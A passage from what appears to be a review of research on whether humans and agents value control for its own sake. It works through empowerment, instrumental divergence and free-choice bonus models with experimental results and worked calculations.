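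Researchers also can't use the game to distinguish control from variety. A given pair always makes the same thing, so every additional outcome is one the player can produce reliably.

A larger difficulty is that someone who only enjoys discovering elements also has good reason to make the element "human", since it leads to 83 further discoveries. Matching pairs for success controls for the appeal of succeeding on the present attempt, but not for the appeal of the later successes it makes possible. In Tiny Alchemy, players also earned money for each of those later successes. Players might also keep going after making "human" because there is then more to find. The results are good evidence that people plan for what an object will let them do, but they don't show that people value options for their own sake.

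### Adults, children and artificial agents

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, calculated empowerment with its usual formula. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 who played the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being told about a score or an aim.

The researchers compared three measures with the players' progress. Entropy measured the variety of situations a player had been in. Information gain was higher for actions that the player had rarely tried in a given situation: a first attempt added 0.69 and a tenth added 0.10. Empowerment was calculated from the results that each player had seen their own actions produce, and the results of untried actions were assumed to be random. It therefore measured the control that players had discovered, so being able to build a table did not raise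 the empowerment of a player who had never tried to build one.

In both adults and children, those who made more progress had higher entropy and higher empowerment. Information gain was not consistently associated with progress, perhaps because players can raise it by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety is more useful early on and seeking control more useful later.

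The result for information gain may depend on details of the analysis. According to one abstract of *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), an earlier workshop version of the study, human exploration correlated with all three measures. Another version of the abstract lists only entropy and empowerment as consistent correlates.

Adults had higher entropy and empowerment than children and all the artificial agents. Two of these agents earned rewards for finding novel or varied situations, and a third earned them for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. None had empowerment as its goal, so the comparison can't show how well an agent seeking empowerment would explore.

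The correlations don't show the players' motives either. A player who makes a pickaxe to get stone will discover more control than one who never makes a pickaxe, even if neither cares about control. Some children talked about such goals as they played ("I need meat!"). Among the ten who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often tended to make more progress, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is very small, but setting goals could explain exploration in both Crafter and Little Alchemy without any general wish for empowerment.

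### Control and variety in star machines

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety with three machines that changed the size of stars, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. The first produced the same size from every slot, the second produced a size that matched the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. The researchers describe the first as controllable but not variable. Strictly, though, it offers no control over size, because the choice of slot makes no difference. The three machines are equivalent to the Same, Sorted and Shuffled rooms.

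After watching the machines and using them to make various objects, 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults said which one they would keep to "work to make new things":

| Machine | Empowerment over size | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size from every slot | 0 | 31% | 18% |
| Size matches slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% |
| Random size | 0 | 20% | 7% |

The paper prints the last figure as 66.7%, evidently a misprint for 6.67%, since 75% of adults chose a different machine. Most of the adults who didn't choose the empowering machine preferred the predictable one to the random one, although neither offers control over size. This suggests they liked certainty as well as control.

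People who have to make new things have a practical reason to want control, so Yiu and colleagues also asked participants which machine they would keep for play. Adults still preferred the empowering machine (59%), but children chose about evenly among the three, with 31% picking the empowering one. The adults' answers are the better evidence that people like control even when they have no particular use for it. However, the adults had just used the machines to make stars, hats and light bulbs on request, and may have kept choosing the machine that had been most useful.

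A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other it was the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. When asked about brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Even young children can evidently tell which features they control, but the children were given a goal in each question, so their answers don't show whether they value control without one.

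### Learning causes by seeking control

Gopnik (2024) argued in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* that seeking empowerment and learning about causes are closely related. On a widely held philosophical account, X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. An agent has high empowerment when changes in its actions reliably change what happens. Looking for actions with varied and reliable effects should therefore help an agent discover causes, and knowing the causes should help it produce the effects it wants. For example, a child who discovers that a moving stick pushes whatever it touches can later use the stick to reach a toy.

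Yiu and colleagues support this argument with research on infants. Infants as young as three months learned to kick to move a mobile when experimenters tied it to one of their feet with a ribbon. They also alternated between kicking and keeping still, which reduces the movement they see but helps show whether kicking causes it. In another experiment, infants learned to turn their heads to set off a display and kept doing so while barely glancing at it. They smiled when their actions produced the effect but not when it occurred regardless of what they did.

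Yiu and colleagues go further and claim that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, but this isn't true on the standard definition. The Sorted room offers 1 bit of empowerment whether or not a visitor knows which button brings food, although only an informed visitor can use it to get what they want. Learning that the buttons in the Shuffled room do nothing improves a person's causal model without giving them any control.

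Seeking control can also hinder learning, because an agent that stays where it already has many options may never build the model it needs to estimate empowerment elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Competence* therefore combines empowerment with information gain, which rewards actions that improve the model.

People seem to combine the two as well. Dai and Gopnik (2025), in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, had 40 adults mix coloured objects to find a hidden rule, then answer questions about new mixtures. An increase of one standard deviation in an action's empowerment raised the odds of choosing it by 49%, compared with 12% for information gain and 10% for entropy. People whose choices had higher empowerment answered more questions correctly, while information gain and entropy did not predict success. In a second experiment, 40 adults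 tried to find which features of an object set off a detector. These participants also favoured actions high in empowerment and information gain, and both measures predicted correct answers. Participants in both experiments could earn a bonus for performing well, so they may have sought control because it helped them learn.

Knowledge could also extend what a person is able to learn next. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose representational empowerment, a measure that treats changes to one's own model of the world as the actions and the resulting models as the outcomes. In their experiment, 70 people investigated how the temperature, colour and weight of flasks affected one another. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which property people chose to change, while representational empowerment best predicted how finely they chose to observe the results.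 They chose medium detail most often (43% of the time), which was precise enough for the goals they had to reach and less noisy than fine detail.

### Novelty and uncertainty

Children seem to explore differently from adults. In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (2024), Brändle, Kessler and colleagues found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment than adults and more on uncertainty, though the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the gap came from a difference in strategy, not from different ideas about which elements go together. Empowerment's weaker influence in children is surprising if people have an innate drive for it, although children may find it harder to plan several steps ahead.

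In the first Little Alchemy study, "uncertainty" meant how seldom a player had used an element, which is close to novelty. But a stronger preference for novelty probably doesn't explain the age difference. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* reports that people of all ages had a similar preference for novel options, but that adults tended to avoid options with uncertain rewards, while children treated them like any others.

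Novelty can also attract adults to places that offer little control. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people clicked through a network of images in search of one that paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the images formed a region that paid nothing. From each one, two of the three available actions led to another image in the region at random, and the third led out.

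Participants had to find a paying image five times, and the experimenters arranged the network so that each person would in practice always reach the same one. Those who found the 4-franc image had nothing to gain by searching further, yet some kept returning to the random region. The 2-franc group had a reason to search for something better, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining rounds. A model that rewards novelty explained people's choices better than models that reward surprise, information gain or only money. It predicted over 40% of individual actions in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

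Modirshanechi and colleagues didn't fit an empowerment model, but we can work out what one would predict. Inside the random region, a person can choose only between leaving and jumping to an unpredictable image, which gives 1 bit of empowerment over one step. On most images along the route to the money, the three actions lead to three different places, which gives 1.58 bits. An agent seeking empowerment over one step should therefore leave the region. People looking for a hidden prize may have more reason to seek novelty than people at play, but empowerment can't be the main explanation of their behaviour here.

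### Separating empowerment from its rivals

None of these experiments separates empowerment from novelty, information gain and expected success all at once. To do so, an experimenter could let people play with five machines, each with four buttons and a lamp:

| Machine | Effect of pressing a button | Empowerment | New colours | Information gain | Chance of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | each button lights its own colour | 1.6 bits | no | 0 | 80% |
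| Random | any button lights one of the same four colours at random | 0 | no | 0 | 80% |
| Novel | any button lights a colour never seen before, at random | 0 | yes | 0 | 80% |
| Unknown | all buttons light the same colour, either red or blue | 0 | no | 0.8 bits | 80% |
| Reliable | any button lights white | 0 | no | 0 | 100% |

The Control machine's lamp fails on a fifth of presses, so the machine has an empowerment of 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6 bits. On the Unknown machine, red and blue are equally likely, and the first press has an 80% chance of revealing which it is. People who seek empowerment should prefer the Control machine, while those who seek novelty, information or success should prefer the Novel, Unknown or Reliable machine, respectively. Someone who only wants variety should like the Random machine as much as the Control machine.

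For this to work, participants would first have to practise until they understood how each machine behaves, and the Unknown machine would need a new hidden colour on every visit. They would also have to like all the colours equally, or they might choose the Control machine to get a favourite. Finally, the experimenter would have to pay everyone the same amount and make sure no press unlocked anything further. In Little Alchemy, by contrast, an element that gives a player more options also leads to more discoveries.

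## Instrumental divergence, or how much the choice of action matters

Experimenters can hold money and uncertainty constant more easily with slot machines than with a crafting game. Mimi Liljeholm and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, have used slot machines to test whether people prefer rooms where their choice of machine matters. They measure how much it matters with instrumental divergence, the difference between the outcome probabilities of the available actions. If every action has the same outcome probabilities, the choice makes no difference and the divergence is zero.

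### The formula

The measure is a standard one from statistics, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two actions, it compares each action's outcome probabilities with the average of the two:

divergence = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂ [P₁(o) / P\*(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂ [P₂(o) / P\*(o)]

Here P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o after the first and second action, and P\*(o) is their average. Each sum covers all outcomes.

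In Mistry and Liljeholm's experiment, the most flexible rooms held two machines with these probabilities:

| | Blue token | Red token | Green token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second machine | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average (P\*) | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

For the first machine, blue adds 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35) = 0.7 and red adds 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) = 0. Green adds nothing because the machine never delivers it. The second machine's total is also 0.7, with green in place of blue, so the divergence is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.7 bits. Some of the group's papers report this divergence as 0.49 because they use natural logarithms.

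### Divergence and empowerment

Mutual information gives the same figure. Suppose someone plays the two machines equally often and an observer sees only the tokens. A blue or green token, which comes up 70% of the time, identifies the machine and so provides 1 bit of information. A red token provides none, so the average token carries 0.7 bits about the choice of machine.

Instrumental divergence is the mutual information between action and outcome for an agent that takes every action equally often. One-step empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all possible action probabilities, so instrumental divergence can never exceed it.

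Instrumental divergence and empowerment are equal in Mistry and Liljeholm's rooms and in all four imaginary rooms. They differ when some actions are redundant. If the Sorted room gets a second food button, its empowerment stays at 1 bit but its divergence falls to 0.92, because choosing each button equally often now produces food two-thirds of the time. The person in the room has lost nothing, so empowerment is the better measure of what they can do when many options overlap.

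### Kinds of outcome, not their worth

Divergence depends on what the outcomes are, regardless of how much anyone wants them. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) explains why with the example of someone who is equally hungry and thirsty and must choose which of two environments to spend a long time in.

Suppose the choice is between the Sorted room and the Same room. If we calculated divergence from worth, it would be 0 in the Sorted room whenever hunger and thirst were equal, because both buttons would deliver something equally good. After a large meal without a drink, only water would be worth having, and the divergence would rise to 1 bit. A measure that fluctuates like this is a poor guide to where to settle, and here it would not reflect the Sorted room's advantage at the moment of choosing. If we calculate divergence from food and water themselves, it stays at 1 bit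 in the Sorted room.

Instrumental divergence has the same drawback as empowerment. Two buttons that deliver different grains of sand have as much divergence as two buttons that deliver food and water.

Liljeholm also suggests that an agent could use divergence to decide when thinking is worth the effort, much as Lieder, Goodman and Huys proposed for estimates of control.

### Choosing a room

*The Role of Outcome Divergence in Goal-Directed Choice* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2015) first tested for a preference for instrumental divergence with 20 students. In each round, students chose between two rooms with two machines each, then made six plays there. In one room the machines had different probabilities, as in the table above, and in the other they were identical. When the average pay was equal, students chose the room with different machines 66% of the time.

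In the 2016 experiment, another 24 students also clearly preferred the flexible room when expected pay was equal. Their average preference was about one standard deviation above indifference (d = 1.02). They earned almost the same in both kinds of room, $10.84 per round in flexible rooms and $10.72 in the others. The students knew from the start that the money wasn't real.

In some rounds, the tokens had values that made one room pay more on average. Mistry and Liljeholm found a strong preference for the flexible room when it had the higher average, and no significant preference either way when it had the lower one. They took this as a sign that students gave up money for control. But their averages assume that people play both machines equally often, and someone in a flexible room can stick to the better one:

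| Token values | Identical machines | Different machines, played equally | Different machines, always the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | $1.70 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Flexible room has the lower average | $2.30 | $1.95 | $2.30 |
| Flexible room has the higher average | $1.60 | $1.95 | $2.30 |

A student who always played the better machine would lose nothing by choosing the flexible room in the second row, and would gain 70 cents per play by choosing it in the third. Someone who cared only about money should therefore be indifferent between the rooms in the second row and strongly prefer the flexible room in the third. The experiment found this pattern, but an interest in money alone would explain it, so it is not evidence that students paid for control.

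The 2015 students' choices fit this account less well. They chose the flexible room 81% of the time when its average pay was higher but only 33% when it was lower, although the better machine in each room paid the same. They may have judged rooms partly by average pay, or preferred a room in which they couldn't pick the wrong machine.

### When a computer plays

Flexible rooms also offer more variety, because they yield three colours of token instead of two. In a second experiment, 24 students could play one room in each pair themselves, while a computer played the other by alternating between the machines. Students favoured the flexible room more when they could play it themselves than when the computer played it (p = 0.025). When the computer played the flexible room, choices were close to even.

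That even split could also mean that students liked both variety and playing for themselves, and that the two preferences cancelled out. *The Influence of Schizotypal Traits on the Preference for High Instrumental Divergence* (Liljeholm, Mistry and Koh), a replication with 60 students, makes this unlikely. When both rooms had identical machines, students showed no significant preference for playing for themselves, so there was no sign of a preference that could have offset a taste for variety. They did prefer to play for themselves when both rooms were flexible.

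Liljeholm and colleagues also gave these students a questionnaire about schizotypal traits, milder forms of experiences associated with schizophrenia. Those who reported more withdrawal and less enjoyment had a weaker preference for flexible self-play rooms (a correlation of −0.33), but not for rooms that paid more. This could mean that people value control separately from money, or that the traits make people less inclined to plan ahead. Planning matters less when they only have to compare two amounts.

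### Divergence as a stand-in for reward

If people treat divergence as a kind of reward, a model that adds it to money should predict their choices better than money alone. Norton and Liljeholm, in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, tested this with 26 people in a brain scanner. The stakes were real this time, as each participant received the winnings from one randomly selected round, up to $15. The model gives each room a value of:

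room value = sum of the two machines' expected pay + w × divergence

The weight w is how much a person values divergence, estimated from that person's choices. Suppose w is 0.5, divergence is measured in bits, and every machine pays $1.70 on average. A room with two identical machines has a value of 3.40, while one with a divergence of 0.7 has a value of 3.40 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.75. This person would be indifferent between the second room and one whose identical machines paid about $1.88 each.

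The researchers compared the divergence model with one that counts only average pay and another that also allows for how often each participant picked the better machine. They scored each model by its errors plus a penalty for extra parameters, so lower scores are better. In rounds where at least one room offered real control, the divergence model scored 18.7, compared with 22.3 for the average-pay model and 21.1 for the other. In the remaining rounds, the average-pay model did slightly better than the divergence model (35.2 versus 36.3), as expected if divergence matters only to people who can use it.

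In rounds with real control, the difference between the rooms' values in the divergence model also predicted activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that responds to the value of many things, including food and money. This fits the idea that the brain puts control and money on a common scale. But the same activity could appear if people expected to earn more in the flexible room.

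### Planning for changes in value

Participants had good reason to expect this. Token values changed about every fourth round in the 2016 experiment, and always after students had committed to a room. The instructions in the 2015 version warned students that this might happen.

We can estimate what flexibility was worth to the students. Suppose a student chooses a room while all machines pay $1.70, and the values then change before the first play. If both unequal sets of values are equally likely, a room with identical machines will pay either $2.30 or $1.60 per play, an average of $1.95. A flexible room will pay $2.30 either way, as long as the student switches to the better machine. That is 35 cents more per play, or $2.10 over six plays. With a one in four chance of a change, the flexible room is worth about 53 cents more per round. This advantage depends on what students could expect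 when they chose, so it holds even though earnings in the experiment were nearly equal.

The auto-play results fit this explanation too. A computer that alternates between the machines can't take advantage of a change in values, so a flexible room is worth more only to someone who plays it themselves. When the machines are identical, people have no financial reason to prefer self-play.

Norton and Liljeholm's models can't separate an intrinsic preference for divergence from planning for changes in token values. They calculate pay from the last token values that participants had seen, and none includes the possibility that the values will change. A person who planned for changes would choose flexible rooms more often than these models predict from money alone, which would raise the fitted weight on divergence.

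Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, therefore built a model of a person who plans for changes. Before choosing a room, this person considers the amounts that each colour might turn out to be worth, from a loss of $3 to a gain of $3, and works out what the better machine would pay in each case. We can apply a simplified version to the four imaginary rooms by assuming that food and water will each turn out to be worth 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability:

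| Room | Divergence | Planner's expected reward per press |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Noisy | 0.28 bits | 0.3 |
| Shuffled | 0 | 0 |
| Same | 0 | 0 |

In the Sorted room, for example, the planner gets 1 unless both outcomes are worth −1, which has a one in four chance, so the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The planner maximizes only reward, yet it ranks the rooms in order of their divergence. The Noisy room, however, is worth 60% as much to the planner as the Sorted room, while its divergence is only 28% as high.

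Liljeholm tested the models on 120 online participants, who could earn up to $7 on top of a fixed payment. Pie charts showed each machine's probabilities, and participants learned what the colours were worth only after choosing a room. Compared with the divergence model, the planning model fitted their choices better and led simulated players to earn slightly more. Liljeholm concluded that people use divergence in planning but do not find it rewarding in itself.

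One comparison in the experiment supports this more directly. In some pairs of rooms, only the room with higher divergence let participants avoid one colour completely, which is useful if that colour turns out to cost money. In other pairs, both rooms allowed this. The preference for higher divergence was stronger in the first kind of pair, but the difference was significant only when participants could play that room themselves.

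The preference for control was small overall. Participants chose the room with the higher divergence 58% of the time when they would play in either room, and 54% when the computer would. But the rooms differed less than before, with divergences of at most 0.29 bits. Participants also avoided rooms with identical machines even when the computer played, which neither model predicted. The divergence model's poorer score may partly reflect the scoring method's penalty for its extra parameter. Some participants may have combined planning with a taste for control, but no model included both.

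### Keeping the values fixed

The later experiments used real payments, which resolves the objection that the money was fictitious. The objection about changing values still applies to them, and also to Giovanni and Liljeholm's 2026 task, in which participants again learned the colours' values after choosing a room. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed the same.

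An experimenter could test this by making every token worth 10 cents for the whole session and checking that participants understood and believed it. All machines would then pay the same on every play, so planning for reward would give no reason to prefer any room. The experimenter could tell a second group that the values will change. If both groups preferred flexible self-play rooms equally strongly, planning for changes within the task could not explain the preference. If the preference were weaker in the first group, the difference would show how much of it depends on expected changes.

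The experimenter could vary control without changing the tokens by borrowing a method from *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, in which the computer sometimes replaces the option a person selects with the other one. Swapping the option on a fifth of the presses in the Sorted room would turn it into the Noisy room. Participants who value control should become less willing to pay for the room as the swaps become more frequent.

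A lasting preference would be more informative than no preference. When all tokens are worth the same, participants may stop caring which colour they get, so indifference between the rooms might only mean that they saw nothing worth controlling. Food and drink would hold their interest better, but people's appetites for them change, which makes flexibility useful again. Even a preference that persisted with fixed values could be a habit from everyday life, where flexibility is often useful.

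## The free-choice bonus in reinforcement-learning models

The two-stage task keeps the chances and values of rewards nearly fixed. In the first stage of each trial, participants pick one of two symbols, "free" or "forced". If they pick "free", they choose between two abstract pictures; otherwise, they must select the picture that is marked. The selected picture then brings either a reward or nothing. The design goes back to a 1970 experiment by Voss and Homzie, in which rats preferred a maze path that offered a choice of routes over a direct path, although both led to the same outcome.

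Jérôme Munuera and colleagues used this task in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023). Participants first practised free and forced trials equally often, without being able to pick between them. The experimenters told them that the chances of reward would stay the same in the test. Participants therefore had time to learn which pictures led to rewards, and had little left to discover by picking "free".

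### How a bonus produces a preference

The model adds a bonus, b, to the outcome of every picture that a person selects freely. After each free choice, the value of the selected picture changes as follows:

picture's value ← picture's value + α × (reward + b − picture's value)

Here α is the learning rate, and the reward is 1 or 0. The rule for forced trials is the same but without b. The value of the symbol "free" then follows the value of the better picture behind it:

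value of "free" ← value of "free" + α × (better picture's value − value of "free")

Suppose that α is 0.5, b is 0.2 and all values start at 0. One free picture and the forced picture always bring a reward. The table shows the values after each of three trials of each kind, assuming the person always selects the rewarded picture. The symbol's value lags behind the picture's because it changes first on each trial.

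| Trials of each kind | Forced picture | "Forced" | Free picture | "Free" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Many | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the long run, "free" is worth exactly b more than "forced". The same is true if rewards are uncertain, because the bonus also applies when no reward comes.

The model converts this difference into a probability of picking "free":

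p(free) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of "free" − value of "forced") / τ))

The temperature, τ, sets how random the person's choices are. With a bonus of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.35, the person picks "free" 64% of the time. But a bonus of 0.4 with a temperature of 0.7 gives the same result, so we can't tell how much a person values choosing from this percentage alone. To find that out, an experimenter has to increase the reward for "forced" and see when people switch.

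### Measuring the bonus

In their first experiment, with 58 people, Munuera and colleagues kept the best available chance of reward equal for both symbols. Most participants went through these three blocks of trials:

| Forced picture | Better free picture | Worse free picture | Picked "free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 66% |

On average, participants picked "free" 64% of the time, with no significant differences between blocks. In the last block, a free choice could at best match the forced reward, and a mistake would lose it. Participants made a few mistakes and received a reward on 98.9% of free trials, compared with 100% of forced ones.

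A second experiment, with 36 people, put a price on choosing. The free pictures always paid 75% and 25% of the time, while the forced picture paid 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants picked "free" on 68%, 49% and 39% of trials respectively. From these choices, Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would be indifferent if the forced picture paid 88% of the time. For someone who always selects the better free picture, the bonus then follows directly:

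0.75 + b = 0.88, so b = 0.13

Choosing was therefore worth about 13% of a reward. The raw percentages would give a bonus of about 0.10, since they cross 50% when the forced picture is rewarded close to 85% of the time. Still, a single bonus of 0.13 fits the group's choices quite well. With a temperature of 0.17, it predicts that people will pick "free" 68%, 54% and 40% of the time.

The rewards were green euro signs on a screen, and participants were not paid for each one. They expected €30, plus another €10 if they performed every trial correctly. Giving up a 13% chance of a euro sign therefore didn't cost them a definite amount of money, and people might give up less for a choice if it did. Munuera and colleagues accept that large enough payments could abolish the preference for choice.

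### Pessimistic learners

The steady average in the first experiment hides two groups of people who responded in opposite ways. As rewards became more certain, most people picked "free" more often, but some picked it less. To explain the second group, the model allows the value of "free" to depend partly on the worse picture:

value of "free" = w × better picture's value + (1 − w) × worse picture's value

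A person with a w of 1 considers only the better picture, while a person with a lower w also allows for ending up with the worse one. For someone with a w of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.13, "free" is worth 0.13 more than "forced" in the 50% block, where both pictures are equally good. In the 75% block, "free" is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.78, only 0.03 more than "forced". In the last block, it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.13 = 0.93, which is 0.07 less than "forced", so this person likes choosing but comes to avoid it as mistakes become more serious.

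The pessimistic version fit 16 of the 58 participants best, and for 14 of these 16 the best model also included a bonus. The most pessimistic people avoided "free" even though they rarely or never selected the worse picture when they had the choice. The best model included a bonus for 33 of the 41 people who preferred "free" overall. People with larger bonuses tended to pick "free" more often (a correlation of 0.37), but a tendency to repeat the previous first-stage choice was not significantly related to how often people picked "free".

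Gaskett introduced this formula for pessimism in a 2003 reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) applied it to anxiety in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*. They propose that anxious people do not trust themselves to act well later, and so see future choices as chances to go wrong. In their simulations, pessimistic agents had a weaker preference for free choice. Zorowitz and colleagues predict that anxious people will show a weaker or reversed preference, but they did not test this.

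### A bonus or a fixed bias

People might be inclined to press the "free" symbol without valuing anything that follows. A model can represent this inclination as a constant added to "free" when the person chooses. The constant doesn't enter the learning rule, so the values of the pictures stay accurate. A free-choice bonus instead raises the value of the free pictures, so a person should still prefer them when there is no further choice to make.

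The bonus fitted people's choices better than the fixed bias did. In the second experiment, participants estimated each picture's chance of reward. They overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones, but to about the same extent for free and forced pictures. For example, they put the worse free picture's chance at about 35% on average, when it was really 25%. That is still far below the better one's 75%, so these errors can't explain why people preferred "free".

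### Learning more from chosen gains

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, propose that people learn more from an unexpected gain if they chose the action that led to it. This would explain the free-choice bonus without requiring choice itself to be rewarding.

This could help the brain with credit assignment. When a reward arrives, the brain has to strengthen only the connections responsible for the successful action, but the dopamine signal that drives learning spreads widely. In the proposed solution, a circuit detects when the brain has just selected an action and amplifies the dopamine signal at that moment (Brown University, 2014). A preference for chosen things would then be a by-product.

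To test this, Cockburn and colleagues had 80 people learn about Japanese characters that led to gains or losses of points. Participants chose freely between pairs from one set of six characters. In a second set of six, the computer marked the character they had to take. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* that each free choice and its result had an exact copy among the forced trials, so any simple learning rule would give a free character and its forced counterpart the same value.

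In the final test, participants preferred the three freely chosen characters that mostly brought gains to their forced counterparts, but showed no such preference for characters that mostly brought losses. A constant bonus for every self-chosen outcome would also have raised the value of the losing characters, so this result favours stronger learning from gains as the explanation.

We can work out the effect of amplified learning in Munuera's task by supposing that gains count double after a free choice:

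after a reward: value ← value + 2α × (1 − value)

after no reward: value ← value + α × (0 − value)

If rewards come half the time, the free picture's value settles where the average increase equals the average decrease. This happens when 2 × (1 − value) = value, which gives a value of 2/3. A forced picture with the same rewards settles at 1/2, so the free picture is overvalued by about 0.17.

If rewards are certain, the values of the free and forced pictures both rise toward 1. Doubling the effect of gains only makes the free picture's value rise faster. With α at 0.1, the free picture's value is 0.93 after 12 rewards and the forced picture's is 0.72, but after 48 rewards both are above 0.99. Amplified learning thus predicts a temporary preference for "free" when rewards are certain. In Munuera's experiment, this preference averaged 66% and remained steady throughout the test.

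This is good evidence against amplified learning as the only explanation, although a very slow learner could keep some preference for the whole session. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that the two mechanisms are hard to tell apart in most situations, and say that definitive claims will probably need tasks designed to separate them.

The simple doubling rule doesn't fully explain Cockburn's results either. It gives a value of 0.33 to a picture rewarded 20% of the time, which is 0.13 too high, and 0.89 to one rewarded 80% of the time, which is 0.09 too high. The rule therefore predicts a larger bias for poor options, but participants showed the bias only for good ones. Cockburn and colleagues' full model, which has separate pathways for promoting and suppressing an action, reproduces this pattern.

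Participants' genes provided some support for a link with dopamine. Cockburn and colleagues examined the gene DARPP-32, which affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. People with one variant showed the greatest bias for characters that were rewarded 80% of the time, while the others showed the greatest bias for those rewarded 60% of the time. But Niv and colleagues point out that the genetic difference probably doesn't affect the amplification, so it can't show how the amplification works. They suggest that people may simply attend more closely when they have to earn a reward by choosing well.

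### Chosen and imposed actions

Valérian Chambon and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments in which about 100 people won or lost money after actions that were sometimes freely chosen and sometimes imposed, according to ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). Participants gave more weight to gains than to losses when learning from free choices, but weighted the two equally when learning from imposed ones.

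In some trials, participants also saw what the other option would have brought. Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren’t Told What Choices to Make* reports that people who had chosen freely learned more when their own option won and when the rejected option would have lost. Both outcomes confirm that they had chosen well, so Chambon and colleagues call the tendency a choice-confirmation bias. The abstract reproduced in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* adds that the bias did not depend on how common rewards were, or on whether participants chose by pressing a key or by not pressing one. In simulations, learners with this bias performed best, whether rewards were rare or common.

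This supports the asymmetry that the doubling rule requires. If a free choice amplified gains and losses equally, the two effects would cancel out and the free picture's value would settle at the true chance of reward. It is less clear whether the brain's response to feedback is as asymmetric, since Schütz-Bosbach and co-authors describe evidence that freedom of choice increases the processing of positive and negative feedback alike.

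Habit could produce similar behaviour, because someone who tends to repeat earlier choices will stay with an option after a loss, just like someone who learns little from losses. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) considers this alternative. People do seem more inclined to repeat free choices. In *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, participants repeated a task more often after choosing it than after being assigned it, and a stable liking for one of the tasks did not fully explain this. Habit might also explain why Cockburn's participants showed no bias for losing characters, since people choose such characters less often and have less chance to form a habit.

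### Picking the highest estimate

A person can also prefer "free" when their estimates are noisy and they plan to pick whichever picture seems best. Zorowitz and colleagues explain that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be higher than a single one.

For example, suppose that every picture pays half the time and that a person has tried each one twice. Their estimate for a picture is the share of those tries that paid, so it is 0 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. The higher of two such estimates is 1 with probability 7/16, 0.5 with probability 8/16 and 0 with probability 1/16. On average:

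7/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 0.5 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.69

The single forced picture has an average estimate of 0.5, so "free" seems better by 0.19. A pessimistic agent that weights the better and worse pictures equally would not prefer "free", because the higher estimate averages 0.69 and the lower 0.31, and their midpoint is also 0.5.

When rewards are certain, the estimates have no noise, so taking the maximum does not inflate the value. The good free picture has an estimate of 1, the bad one has 0, and the higher of the two equals the forced picture's estimate.

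| Explanation | Overvaluation at 50% | Overvaluation at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Chosen gains count double | 0.17 | 0 in the long run |
| Highest estimate after two tries each | 0.19 | 0 |

People picked "free" about equally often in the two blocks (65% and 66%), as the bonus predicts. In the 50% block, they picked it less often at the start than later, which is a further problem for the explanation based on the highest estimate. If experience makes estimates more reliable, that explanation predicts a preference that starts high and then falls as the overvaluation shrinks. After 24 tries of each picture, for instance, the overvaluation would be only about 0.06.

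The certain block also rules out the related explanation that people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen. Psychologists find this effect after choices between options of similar value, when people have some reason to doubt their decision, but a choice between a certain reward and no reward gives them no such reason.

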